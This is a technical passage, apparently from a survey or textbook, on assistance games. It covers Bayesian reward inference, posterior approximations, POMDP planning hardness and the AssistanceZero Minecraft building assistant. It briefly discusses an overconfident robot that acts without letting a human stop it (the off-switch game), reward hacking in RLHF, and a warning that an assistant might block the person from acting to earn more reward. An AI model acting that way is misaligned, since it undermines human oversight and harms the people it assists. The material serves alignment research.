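Preferences can be better or worse evidence than demonstrations alone, depending on how good the demonstrations are. Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX, which learns from preferences, with standard Bayesian inference, which assumes that the demonstrator acts almost optimally. They used grid worlds small enough to run both methods and measured how much less reward the learned policy earned than the best policy. With 30 imperfect but ranked demonstrations, the average loss was 0.006 for Bayesian REX and 3.158 for standard inference. With 30 optimal demonstrations and no rankings, the loss was 0.034 for Bayesian REX and 0.006 for standard inference,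 because the comparisons for Bayesian REX had to be made up by pairing the demonstrations with random behaviour.

The larger limitation is that the posterior covers only the 64 weights. Bayesian REX treats the features as certain. If they leave out something people care about, no set of weights can represent it, and the posterior doesn't show that it is missing. Brown and colleagues say their safety bounds hold only if the features are good, the random walk explores well and the preferences are accurate.

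### Simpler descriptions of the posterior

When sampling takes too much computation, one alternative is the Laplace approximation. It finds the single most probable objective, measures how quickly the probability falls in each direction, and treats the posterior as a bell curve with that centre and those widths. This takes one optimisation run and a table with an entry for each pair of parameters. With 64 last-layer weights, the table has 4,096 entries. With a billion weights it would have 10^18, which is one reason for using the method on the last layer only. The approximation uses only the shape of the posterior near its peak. Ramachandran and Amir note that posteriors over rewards typically have several peaks, which makes the highest one unrepresentative. If a person is almost equally likely to be a paperclip-lover or a staple-lover, a Laplace approximation can describe the first in detail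 and give the second almost no probability.

Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation too, as the primer *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains. The modeller chooses a family of simple distributions, and an optimiser searches it for the member closest to the posterior. This takes about as much computation as ordinary training, but the result is limited to the shapes in that family. A common choice is a factorised family, which treats all parameters as independent. That makes the computation much easier but discards correlations, which can be the most important part of a distribution over objectives.

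For example, suppose a robot has two sensors that have always agreed. Its evidence shows how much people care about the two readings together, but little about which one matters. Say the weight on each reading has a standard deviation of 1, and the two weights have a correlation of −0.99. The difference between the weights then has a standard deviation of about 2. The factorised bell curve that best fits this posterior, by the usual measure, has a standard deviation of 0.14 for each weight and 0.2 for the difference, so the robot is ten times too confident about which sensor to follow. This is harmless while the sensors agree, but in one of the inverse reward design experiments, lava resembled the target in one sensor's readings and grass in the other's, so the robot's choice depended on the difference between the weights.

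Amortised inference saves time at the point of use. In one version, developers simulate many people with known objectives and train a network to map behaviour directly to an approximate posterior, so each new case takes only one pass through the network. Training takes a lot of computation, and the network may fail without warning on behaviour unlike its training data, because its output isn't checked against Bayes' rule for each new case. AssistanceZero's learned belief about the goal carries the same risk.

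Modern systems often combine these methods. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read a prompt and a response and output a distribution over a set of hidden factors, most of them close to zero. The reward is a weighted sum of these factors, and the weights have their own distribution. The inference is amortised, because the language model produces the factors' distribution directly, and factorised, because it treats the factors and the weights as independent. The weights' distribution represents uncertainty about what people value in general, while the language model's far more numerous parameters have only a single best estimate.

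A particle approximation keeps a limited set of complete objectives, called particles, and gives each a weight that changes with new evidence. It can represent several peaks and any correlation, and each update requires computing one likelihood per particle. However, the set can miss rare objectives. If an objective has a probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 random particles don't include it, and reweighting can't add it later. Rare combinations are even more likely to be missing. If three types of terrain each have an independent 10% chance of being dangerous, 100 particles will almost certainly include each danger somewhere, but there is only about a 10% chance that any particle includes all three.

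Hadfield-Menell and colleagues seem to have had this problem. Their robot chose paths that did well under the worst objective in its sample. It was much more reliable when it used the worst objective for each step than when it used a single worst objective for the whole path. They suspect that few samples had bad values for every type of terrain at once.

Dropout takes the least compute, because it needs only one trained network. Engineers run the same prediction several times, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, and treat the spread of the answers as uncertainty. But the spread depends partly on how many parts they switch off, and Brown and colleagues cite work showing that it doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulates. It therefore doesn't reliably measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of evidence.

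An ensemble is several networks trained from different random starting points, often on different samples of the data. Where the networks disagree, the data probably don't settle the answer. Five networks need about five times as much compute as one, which Duan and colleagues consider a serious drawback for large reward models, although developers do use ensembles in RLHF. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence that they are right than it may seem, because they share an architecture and most of their data and so can all learn the same mistake.

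### The same games, three kinds of uncertainty

Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with dropout and with an ensemble of five networks. For each Atari game they took four players at different stages of training, plus an idle player that never did anything useful and scored zero. They then asked each method for a cautious estimate of every player's reward, one that the true value should exceed with 95% probability. A good method should put the idle player below the weakest of the four and the strongest above the weakest. Counting across their results for the five games gives:

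| Method | Idle player below the weakest | Strongest player above the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX | 3 of 5 games | 5 of 5 games |
| Dropout | 2 of 5 games | 5 of 5 games |
| Ensemble | 5 of 5 games | 2 of 5 games |

Dropout ranked ordinary players well but often rated the idle one too highly. The ensemble always gave the idle player a low estimate, but it also gave low estimates to good players. With five games and one ensemble per game, this is weak evidence about which method is best, but it does show that a method can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

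Bayesian REX's failures occurred on behaviour unlike its demonstrations. In the game Seaquest, an idle player survives for almost 100,000 frames. The posterior confidently overrated this player, giving it an average reward of 2,472 and a cautious estimate of 843, while no trained player averaged above 56. Most learned rewards for these games favour staying alive, and nothing in the 12 demonstrations showed that survival without playing is worthless. The prior may have made this worse, since it excluded any reward function that gave the worst demonstration a negative total. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked recording of idle play, the average fell to −322 and the cautious estimate to −578.

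Uncertainty can also make good behaviour look bad. In Breakout, a player trained on the most probable reward scored 401, while the best demonstration had scored 32. Its average under the posterior was high, at 98, but the cautious estimate was −370 because none of the demonstrations had reached the upper layers of bricks. Adding two ranked recordings, one from this player and one from an idle player, raised the cautious estimate to 289. In both games, a small amount of well-chosen evidence helped more than a better approximation could have, since even an exact posterior would have been based on only the original 12 demonstrations.

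### How close are the approximations to the true posterior?

The Atari results show whether the estimates were useful, but not whether errors came from the approximation or the model. Telling these apart requires something close to the true posterior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) computed this for ordinary neural networks using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that follows the slope of the probability and so wanders less than a random walk. The distribution of its samples approaches the true posterior as the run gets longer. Every step used the whole training set, and the computation ran on hundreds of Google's specialised AI chips.

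The approximations that need little compute often predicted well but gave different probabilities from the reference. Despite their simple recipe, ensembles came closer to the reference than standard variational inference did, though they still differed from it noticeably.

The carefully computed posterior did worse than expected on data that differed from the training set, such as corrupted images. A posterior depends on the prior, the model and the data, but its predictions on unfamiliar inputs may depend mostly on the prior. Designers of assistance games therefore can't assume that computing the posterior more accurately will make the assistant appropriately cautious in new situations.

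These networks were tiny compared with current language models. Repeating the exercise at that scale would take an enormous amount of compute, so the more practical check is calibration, which means checking whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. But calibration over many cases is a weak substitute for a correct posterior in a particular case. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on language models, reports that methods with good overall calibration often struggle to separate right from wrong answers to a particular question. For example, an assistant that is right about people's wishes 70% of the time, and always reports 70% confidence, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for every request and so doesn't help anyone decide which requests to check.

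### What overconfidence costs

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they want, so a single best guess is not enough. The off-switch game shows that an approximation that is too narrow can come close to being a single best guess.

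Take the same action as before, worth either +10 or −20 to the human. Suppose that exact inference would give it a 0.9 chance of being good, but the robot's approximation gives 0.99. Suppose also that letting her decide is no longer free, because the question takes up 0.5 worth of her time:

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (approximation) | 9.7 | 9.4 |
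| 0.9 (exact posterior) | 7 | 8.5 |

The robot acts without asking and gets 7 on average, when it could have got 8.5 by asking. In a hundred decisions like this, it would take about ten harmful actions that she would have stopped.

The opposite mistake loses much less. If the exact posterior were 0.99 and the approximation gave 0.9, the robot would ask unnecessarily and get an expected payoff of 9.4 instead of 9.7. For a robot that leans towards acting, an unnecessary question lowers the expected payoff by at most 0.5, whereas skipping a necessary one can lower it by many times that. With these payoffs, asking is the best choice whenever the probability that the action is good lies between 0.05 and 0.975. Even a large approximation error doesn't change the decision if the exact and approximate probabilities both fall within that range, but a small error near either end can.

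Even a moderate error can turn a probability of 0.9 into 0.99. Suppose the action is good whenever some weighted combination of features is positive, and the posterior for that combination is a normal distribution. The probability that the action is good is 0.9 if the mean is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, and 0.99 if it is 2.33 standard deviations above. So an approximation with exactly the right mean turns 0.9 into 0.99 if its standard deviation is 55% of the true one. In the example with two sensors, the factorised approximation's standard deviation was only 10% of the true one.

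If the robot makes many similar decisions and people report how they turned out, its designers can catch the error. In 20 decisions, a true success rate of 0.9 would produce two bad outcomes on average. At the claimed rate of 0.99, the chance of two or more would be under 2%. The designers could then widen the distribution until its probabilities matched the record. They have no such record for an action the robot takes only once, or in a situation it has never met.

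## How hard is it to act well on such a distribution?

Suppose an assistant had the exact posterior and could update it instantly. For a single decision, averaging over the candidate objectives would be enough. But most assistants make many decisions, and their early actions affect what they know later.

In the stationery example with two possible objectives (θ = 0.8 or 0.2), let p be the probability that the person prefers paperclips. Making 90 paperclips is worth 18 + 54p on average, making 90 staples is worth 72 − 54p, and making 50 of each is worth 50 whatever p is. If the robot can first ask her which she prefers, at a loss of 3 in value, and make the items on the next turn, it gets 72 − 3 = 69 for every p. It should therefore ask whenever p is between about 0.06 and 0.94.

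To discover this, the robot has to work out what it would believe after each answer and what it would then do. The planner's state therefore includes both the state of the world and the current posterior, and every action can change both. With two candidate objectives the posterior is a single number, but with a thousand it is 999 numbers. These numbers vary continuously, so a planner can't list the states and solve them one at a time.

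Simple planning shortcuts tend to undervalue information. A robot that looks only one turn ahead never asks, because asking lowers its reward by 3 and brings no benefit within that turn. QMDP, another common shortcut, assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. If doing nothing for a turn lowers reward less than asking does, a QMDP robot does nothing, expecting to know her preference by the next turn without having to ask. When it still doesn't know, it does nothing again. Lazarski and Fisac call the assumption optimistic and rarely accurate in ordinary POMDPs. A planner that undervalues information can remove the off-switch robot's incentive to defer, even if the robot's posterior is perfect.

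### How fast the plans multiply

A complete plan for a POMDP specifies an action to take now and, for each possible observation, another plan to follow next. Malik and colleagues use a cooking game in which a person and a robot each prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing on every turn, and only the person knows the recipe. The robot has four actions and can observe four responses. It therefore has 4 plans that last one turn, 1,024 that last two turns, 4.4 trillion that last three, and about 10^51 that last four.

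The standard exact method, value iteration, builds plans backwards from the last turn and keeps only those that are the best choice for at least one posterior. This can remove nearly all the plans, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-complete. The problem they studied is to decide whether some policy can reach a given expected reward within a given number of turns, no larger than the size of the problem's description. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE, including all of NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any PSPACE-complete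 problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

With no limit on the number of turns, the question becomes undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 2003 that no program can correctly determine, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy's expected reward exceeds a given threshold. This matters less for assistance games because they discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, all rewards after the first 149 turns are together worth less than 0.01. A planner can ignore those turns and still come within 0.01 of the best possible value, but it must then solve a finite-horizon problem, and that class of problems is PSPACE-complete.

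In the worst case, assistance games with a fixed human model are no easier than other POMDPs, although only θ is hidden and it usually stays the same. Fern and colleagues proved that their hidden-goal problem is also PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a completely predictable effect.

### An exponential saving

If the human model isn't fixed, the assistant also has to consider how the person will adapt to it. In the reduction by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a coordinator gives the person a rule that lists an action for every candidate objective θ. With five actions and ten candidate objectives, there are 5^10 such rules, and pairing each with one of the assistant's five actions gives about 49 million joint actions on every turn.

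Malik and colleagues found that the planner doesn't need to search through these rules. The person knows θ, and every robot plan under consideration already specifies how the robot will respond to each of her actions. The planner can therefore calculate directly which action is best for her:

value of a plan at (s, θ) = reward now + γ × the largest value, over her possible actions, of the robot's follow-up plan

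Here γ is the discount factor, and the calculation averages over the possible next states. The planner now has to search over only the robot's own five actions, and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. If the person is less than rational, the planner replaces the largest value with an average weighted by how likely she is to take each action, for example under Boltzmann rationality.

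They timed both methods on a version of the cooking game with two ingredients:

| Possible recipes | Standard value iteration | With the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With a third ingredient, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified method took five seconds. The modification also helps approximate planners. POMCP, which simulates possible futures instead of listing every plan, averaged 0.43 out of 1 with 30,000 simulations on a game with four ingredients and four recipes. With the modification, it averaged 0.63 with the same number of simulations, though both scores varied a good deal between runs. The largest game solved had about 10 billion states.

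The saving removes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of objectives, but the number of plans still grows very quickly with the number of turns. The counts above, from 4 plans to 10^51, already include the saving. Without it, a cooking game with only two recipes would have about a billion two-turn plans instead of 1,024. The exact method also stores a value for every objective in every state, so it can't handle anything like the 10^400 possible goals in the Minecraft game. Malik and colleagues say they are still far from handling the high-dimensional, continuous real world.

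### Teaching and being taught

The solutions to the cooking games include behaviour that nobody programmed. Suppose the person wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or tomato soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot starts with the meat. If she ignored the robot, she might add bread in either case, and the robot couldn't tell which meal she wanted. In the best joint solution, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would be unhelpful if she were alone, but here it lets the robot infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have added tomatoes for soup.

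Researchers call the human's behaviour pedagogic because she chooses actions partly for what they convey. They call the robot's interpretation pragmatic because the robot takes her actions as deliberate signals. Lazarski and Fisac show that in some games this kind of reasoning makes the planning problem easy.

Lazarski and Fisac start by generalising the limit in their block-building example, where seeing a block at the side can raise a naive robot's belief in the first shape from 25% to only 40%. If the first shape has prior probability b, the highest belief the robot can reach is 2b/(1 + b), because the same move is one of two equally good ones for an L. The general formula is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)), where k is the number of equally good moves under the true goal and m is the number under the rival goal. In the block example, whenever b is below one third, nothing the person does will make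 the robot build the first shape. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, meaning the person can't correct it.

Their remedy is a short chain of reasoning:

1. A solo person works towards her goal as if the robot weren't there.
2. A naive robot assumes it is watching the solo person, updates its posterior accordingly, and usually picks a good reply.
3. A teaching person predicts the naive robot's replies and chooses the action that leads to the best result.
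4. A pragmatic robot assumes it is watching the teaching person.

Each correctly placed block earns +1 and each wrong one −1. Suppose b is 0.25 and the naive robot chooses its replies with β = 1. The person's next block and the robot's reply then have these expected values:

| What she wants | She puts the block at the side | She puts it on top |
|---|---|---|
| First shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.20 | 1.76 |

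When the person works alone, the two moves are equally good for building an L. When a naive robot is watching, putting the block on top is better because the robot is less likely to make a mistake afterwards. A person who is teaching the robot and wants an L therefore puts the block on top, so a pragmatic robot that sees a block at the side concludes that she wants the first shape.

The robot is certain of this only if it assumes that she is perfectly rational. With the same formulas and b = 0.25, its posterior for the first shape is 40% if it assumes β = 1 for the teaching person, which is no higher than the naive robot's maximum. The posterior rises to 55% at β = 2 and 86% at β = 5.

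Lazarski and Fisac prove that in what they call action-separable games, this one round of reasoning gives an optimal strategy for the whole game, so there is no need to plan over future posteriors. The computation takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side, about as much as planning for a robot that already knows the goal. The class has strict conditions:

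- For every goal, a teaching person's best actions must not be among her best actions for any other goal.
- Signalling must be free, so that her action and the robot's best reply together achieve as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.
- The proof takes the limit in which both players are perfectly rational, and both must know the robot's prior.

The first condition requires at least as many actions as there are goals. The full stationery game fails it, since θ can take any value between 0 and 1 and she has only three options. It also fails the second, because a person with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 by making one of each. A person with five possible actions per turn needs at least 573 turns to single out one of 10^400 goals. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only on simulated block-building, and they leave games where identifying the goal takes several turns to future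 work.

A pragmatic robot also depends on the person teaching. In the block example with b = 0.25, a naive robot always builds an L and is right 75% of the time. If the person teaches, an ideal pragmatic robot is always right. But someone who wants an L and ignores the robot will put the block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then misread her, so its success rate with people who don't teach is only 62.5%. It does better than the naive robot only if more than a third of people teach.

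Simulations by Malik and colleagues support the same conclusion. Across robots trained with different human models, the person and robot made the right recipe more than 90% of the time when the person taught the robot. The success rate was about 70% when a rational person ignored the robot, and about 40% when an error-prone person did. A pilot study found some evidence that real people teach robots, but Malik and colleagues describe it as very preliminary.

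### Learning to cooperate from scratch

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues removed long-term planning and studied how two players can learn to work together over many rounds. In each round, the person sees θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The value of θ may change between rounds.

They assume that the person knows θ and the reward function, so she can work out what any pair of actions would have earned. The assistant never sees θ, but it sees the reward they both received. The robot in the stationery game gets no such signal, so in practice someone would have to supply it, perhaps by rating each result. They also assume that the sequence of θ values is fixed before play begins, so it can't depend on what the players do.

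A joint policy consists of two tables. The person's table gives an action for each objective θ, and the assistant's gives a response to each of her actions. With N objectives, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions, there are M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) pairs of tables. With ten objectives and five actions for each agent, that is 5^15, or about 30 billion.

Regret is the total reward the best fixed pair of tables would have earned in hindsight, minus what the players earned. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a weaker benchmark, 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's reward, and give polynomial-time learning algorithms whose regret relative to it grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as T^(1/2) if the players agree on a code beforehand.

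The algorithms need to optimise only the assistant's table, because once it is fixed, the person can pick whichever action gets the best result for her current θ. The table works like a menu with one entry per human action. Adding an entry never hurts, but it helps less when the menu is already long, because she is more likely to have a good option already. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and efficient methods can approximately maximise them.

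The two rates come from how often the person changes her strategy. She improves her table as the game goes on, but changes it only about √T times. After each change, the assistant has to relearn its responses. Standard methods lose about √(T × number of changes) in total, which is √(T × √T) = T^(3/4). With a shared code, she can announce the new table in a short string of actions, so the assistant avoids most of the relearning.

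These guarantees are slow. With five actions on each side, and ignoring logarithms and unspecified constants, the bound on average regret falls below 0.1 after about 4 billion rounds without a code and 250,000 with one. The learners may do much better in practice. A more serious problem is that the person has to run her half of the algorithm, an optimisation procedure that no real user would follow. The assistant's half is simple and could work with many standard learning methods. It keeps a separate record for each human action of which responses have worked well, and has no posterior over θ.

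Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that 63% is the largest share that an efficient learner can guarantee. For example, a person might need one of many tools and have k buttons to press, with an assistant that responds to each button by bringing a particular toolbox. The toolboxes overlap, and the reward is 1 if the one the assistant brings contains the right tool. With only k buttons, the players have to choose k toolboxes that together contain as many of the tools as possible. With 50 buttons and 1,000 toolboxes, there are about 10^85 ways to choose. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish a collection in which some k toolboxes contain every tool from one in which no k toolboxes contain more than slightly over 63% of the tools.

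So unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee a larger share with regret that is polynomial in the size of the game and grows clearly more slowly than T. RP is the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with errors in only one direction. If RP equalled NP, thousands of problems that researchers have failed to solve efficiently for decades would have fast randomised algorithms.

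The toolbox problem is hard because the person has too few buttons. If she had a button for every tool, she could indicate the one she wanted, and the assistant would only have to learn what each button meant. People who can speak or type have an enormous number of possible signals, so this difficulty is less relevant to a chat assistant than to a robot that watches someone's movements. However, language helps only with objectives that people can put into words.

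The assumption that θ doesn't depend on earlier play is harder to give up. In some games with five human actions and more than five objectives, an adversary who picks each θ after watching the earlier rounds can force any learner to lose at least a third of the available reward per round, compared with the best pair of tables in hindsight. Real preferences change in response to what assistants do, but they aren't chosen to defeat the assistant, so we can't infer from this result how much an assistant would lose with ordinary people.

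### The cost of reaching agreement

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies a more general problem. N agents have their own priors over D possible states and want to agree on M objectives, each a function that assigns a value to every state. They exchange messages until, with probability at least 1 − δ, their expected values for every objective differ by at most ε.

For one person, one AI and one objective, Nayebi proves that perfectly rational agents need at most on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states. D can be very large, since 50 yes-or-no features give about 10^15 possible states. For M objectives and N agents, the bound is MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). Nayebi also proves that for some problems any method needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, so the number of bits becomes exponential if the number of objectives or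 agents is exponential.

The lower bound is small at ordinary sizes. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, one person and one AI must exchange at least about 5.5 bits per objective. For a thousand separate objectives, the bound is less than 700 bytes. It also doesn't depend on D, so it doesn't show that every method needs a lot of communication to reach agreement when the state space is large.

M also differs from the number of candidate objectives in an assistance game. Nayebi treats the CIRL game as having M = 1 because the players share one reward function, however many values θ might have. The players also share a prior, and Nayebi cites Scott Aaronson's earlier result that two rational agents with a common prior need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to approximately agree, whatever the size of the state space. So for an assistance game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, communication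 between ideal agents isn't the bottleneck.

The bound on computation time grows exponentially with D when Nayebi's agents can only sample from each other's beliefs and exchange noisy messages. As an illustration, Nayebi calculates more than 10^(26 billion) basic operations for a problem with a single state, loose tolerances and a common prior. But with only one state there is nothing to be uncertain about, and Nayebi assumes that each agent can evaluate the objective in any state, so the agents could agree after one evaluation each. The number is therefore so large because the bound is loose for that protocol, not because the problem is hard.

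Nayebi suggests that agreement is more feasible when the set of states is small or the posterior is easy to sample from. A posterior made of independent yes-or-no variables, for example, can be sampled in time proportional to the number of variables. This factorised structure can also make a robot overconfident by discarding correlations, so an approximation that speeds up planning may make the posterior worse. In the published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2026), Nayebi argues that with a large set of states and finite samples, rare and very harmful states will get too little coverage, and concludes that oversight should concentrate on the states that matter most for safety.

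### Does worst-case hardness matter in practice?

A PSPACE-completeness proof shows that no fast method solves every problem in a class, unless P = PSPACE, which is widely believed to be false. It does not show how many of the problems people care about are hard, or how much reward a good approximation would lose on them. For example, chess on a board of arbitrary size is provably intractable, yet programs play on the standard board far better than any person.

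Assistance problems often have structure that makes it easier to act well. An assistant doesn't yet need to distinguish between objectives that call for the same action now, so it can start useful work on one of 10^400 possible houses long before it knows which one the person wants. People can also correct mistakes as they happen. Fern and colleagues found a class of problems, less general than their hidden-goal model, in which an assistant that never plans ahead comes nearly as close as possible to matching one that knows the goal. AssistanceZero is further evidence that approximate planning can work in a large game.

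Structure alone doesn't make a problem easy, though, since hidden-goal problems are PSPACE-complete even when the effects of actions are completely predictable. The hardness results rule out a fast planner that is guaranteed to act near-optimally for any objectives in any environment. Developers can test an approximate planner on many problems, but success on those doesn't guarantee that it will correctly estimate the value of asking a question in the next one.

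It would help if an assistant could recognise when its planning method no longer applies. Before returning a strategy, Lazarski and Fisac's algorithm checks whether the game is action-separable from the current state and posterior, and reports failure if it isn't. The assistant could then ask the person what she wants or leave the decision to her. The check relies on the list of goals and the human model that designers give it, so it can detect a game that is too hard for the method but not a goal missing from the list.

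## Has anyone solved a large assistance game?

Before 2025, researchers had tackled only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible objectives. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant for a Minecraft house-building game with about 10^400 possible objectives. They describe such games as tractable, meaning that their assistant helps a great deal. Nobody has shown how close its strategy is to optimal, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider provably optimal learning in assistance games an open problem.

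### The building game

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. On each turn, the person and the assistant can each wait, move one step, break a block or place one. If each choice of location and block type is counted separately, there are more than 20,000 possible actions, though only a small share are valid at any moment. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint. The assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does, and cannot ask questions.

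Here θ is the whole blueprint. An action earns +1 if it brings the building one step closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes it one step further away. The houses come from a collection that volunteers built for an earlier study, and the assistant trains on some and is tested on others. It needs to know very little about the house to help dig out a foundation, but a lot to add the final decorations.

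The number 10^400 is less daunting than it looks. There are that many ways to make 400 separate choices among ten options, or to write a hundred-word request from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Houses also have a regular structure, so you can infer a good deal about a wall from a few of its blocks.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

With a fixed human model the game is a POMDP, and a common way to attack a large POMDP is policy-gradient training. The system plays many episodes and makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues tried PPO, a popular method of this kind, with a simulated builder that had learned to imitate real players:

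| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions the simulated builder took |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| PPO with memory | 0% | 203 |
| PPO without memory | 2.2% | 200 |
| The same, with reward only for its own actions | 3.5% | 200 |
| The same, with extra training on which block to place | 7.2% | 191 |

PPO easily learns to build a house when it can see the blueprint, so its difficulty comes from uncertainty about what to build. Suppose there is a 60% chance, given what the assistant has seen, that a block belongs in a certain spot. Placing it earns 0.2 on average, but each attempt earns either +1 or −1, so it takes about a hundred attempts to distinguish that average from zero. The shared reward also includes the builder's gains and losses, which add more noise. Early in training, the assistant places most blocks incorrectly, so the clearest signal in the data favors building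 nothing.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions reduces the noise, but the result is no longer an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this kind of reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more by stopping the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

They also tried training the PPO network to predict the blueprint, but this cut the best version's share of the house from 7.2% to 2.8%. Apparently, training a network to predict what the person wants isn't enough if nothing uses that prediction to plan.

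### Separating prediction from planning

AlphaZero's search works because the rules of Go determine both the next position and who has won. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on θ, and the assistant knows neither. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both. Its network reads the whole history of play and has four outputs, or heads:

- a policy, which gives a probability to each action the assistant might take;
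- a value, which estimates the reward still to come;
- a belief about θ, which gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house;
- a prediction of the person's next action.

To choose a move, the assistant runs a tree search, 100 simulated sequences of play in training and 20 in testing. Each simulation goes like this:

1. Pick the assistant action with the highest score, where the score is (average value so far) + (policy probability) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this action).
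2. Draw a human action from the network's prediction.
3. Use the rules of the game to work out the new state, and add it to the history.
4. Feed the longer history back into the network to get a new belief about the house, and use the beliefs to estimate the reward.
5. Repeat until the simulation reaches a history that the search hasn't visited before. Take the value head's estimate there and average it into the actions that led to it.

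The assistant then favours the actions that the search visited most. Step 4 matters because the belief changes inside the simulation. If the simulated person places a red block, the network can revise its belief about the whole wall, and the search continues from the revised belief. Unlike a QMDP planner, AssistanceZero can therefore plan for learning a little now and more later.

The search estimates the reward of the human's action using the belief after that action, because a person's choice of block is evidence about what belongs there. It estimates the reward of the assistant's action using the belief from before, because the assistant's choice gives no new information about θ. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, on average, this gives the same answer as using the later belief for both, but with less noise.

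That equality is exact only if the beliefs are coherent. Under Bayes' rule, the current belief equals the average of the possible beliefs after the next observation. Separately trained heads needn't obey this. Suppose the network gives red a probability of 50% and predicts that the person is equally likely to place a red or blue block. If its belief in red would be 90% after a red block and 30% after a blue one, the average is 60%, so the search predicts an average rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of red before any block is placed. Designers could check for this by comparing the current belief with the average next belief on recorded games.

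### How the network learns

After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to reduce a loss with five parts:

loss = KL(search choices ‖ policy) + 0.01 × (predicted value − actual return)² − 3 × log p(true house) − log p(actual human action) + w × KL(new belief ‖ old belief)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first two parts, which come from AlphaZero, train the policy to imitate the search and the value head to match the rewards that followed. The next two train the network to give high probability to the real blueprint and to what the human did.

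The blueprint term trains the network to output a posterior without applying Bayes' rule. This is amortised inference, with the true blueprints as labels. If 70% of the training games with a given history have red at some location, the loss is lowest when the network assigns red a probability of 70% there.

The last term keeps the network's new beliefs close to those it had when it played the game, because otherwise the network overfits to the most recent houses. The term's weight w rises from 0 to 30 over training. The assistant built 25% of the house with this term and 18% without it, but each figure has a margin of about five points, so the difference could be partly chance. An assistant without memory built nothing useful.

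With the same simulated builder as in the PPO tests, the full system built 27% of the house. The builder took 158 actions instead of 200, and the pair finished 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the builder alone.

The assistant did equally well in testing when it skipped the search and followed the policy head. Skipping the search saves a lot of computation, but it makes the design a weaker response to Shah's worry about learned programs. The search chooses actions based on a belief that engineers built in as a separate part. The policy head shares most of the network with the belief but doesn't take it as input, so nothing guarantees that the policy head's choices follow from the assistant's stated uncertainty.

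### Which simulated person?

All this assumes a human model, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two plan for reward, one trained with PPO, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and one with AlphaZero. Three imitate recorded players, and three combine that imitation with tree search, a method called piKL.

The recordings were few. Five people built houses over 18 episodes, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping. The imitation and piKL models each came in versions trained on the solo games, the assisted games or all 18. This table gives results for building alone, with the versions trained on all the data:

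| Human model | Cross-entropy with real actions | House built in 10 minutes | House built in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts what people do. In natural logarithms, a score of 1.89 means the model typically gives a person's actual move a probability of about 15%, while 12.23 means about 1 in 200,000. The PPO model predicts people so poorly because it plays far better than they do. Imitation predicts single moves well, but its small errors accumulate over a long game, so it builds too slowly. piKL predicts almost as well and builds at roughly human speed.

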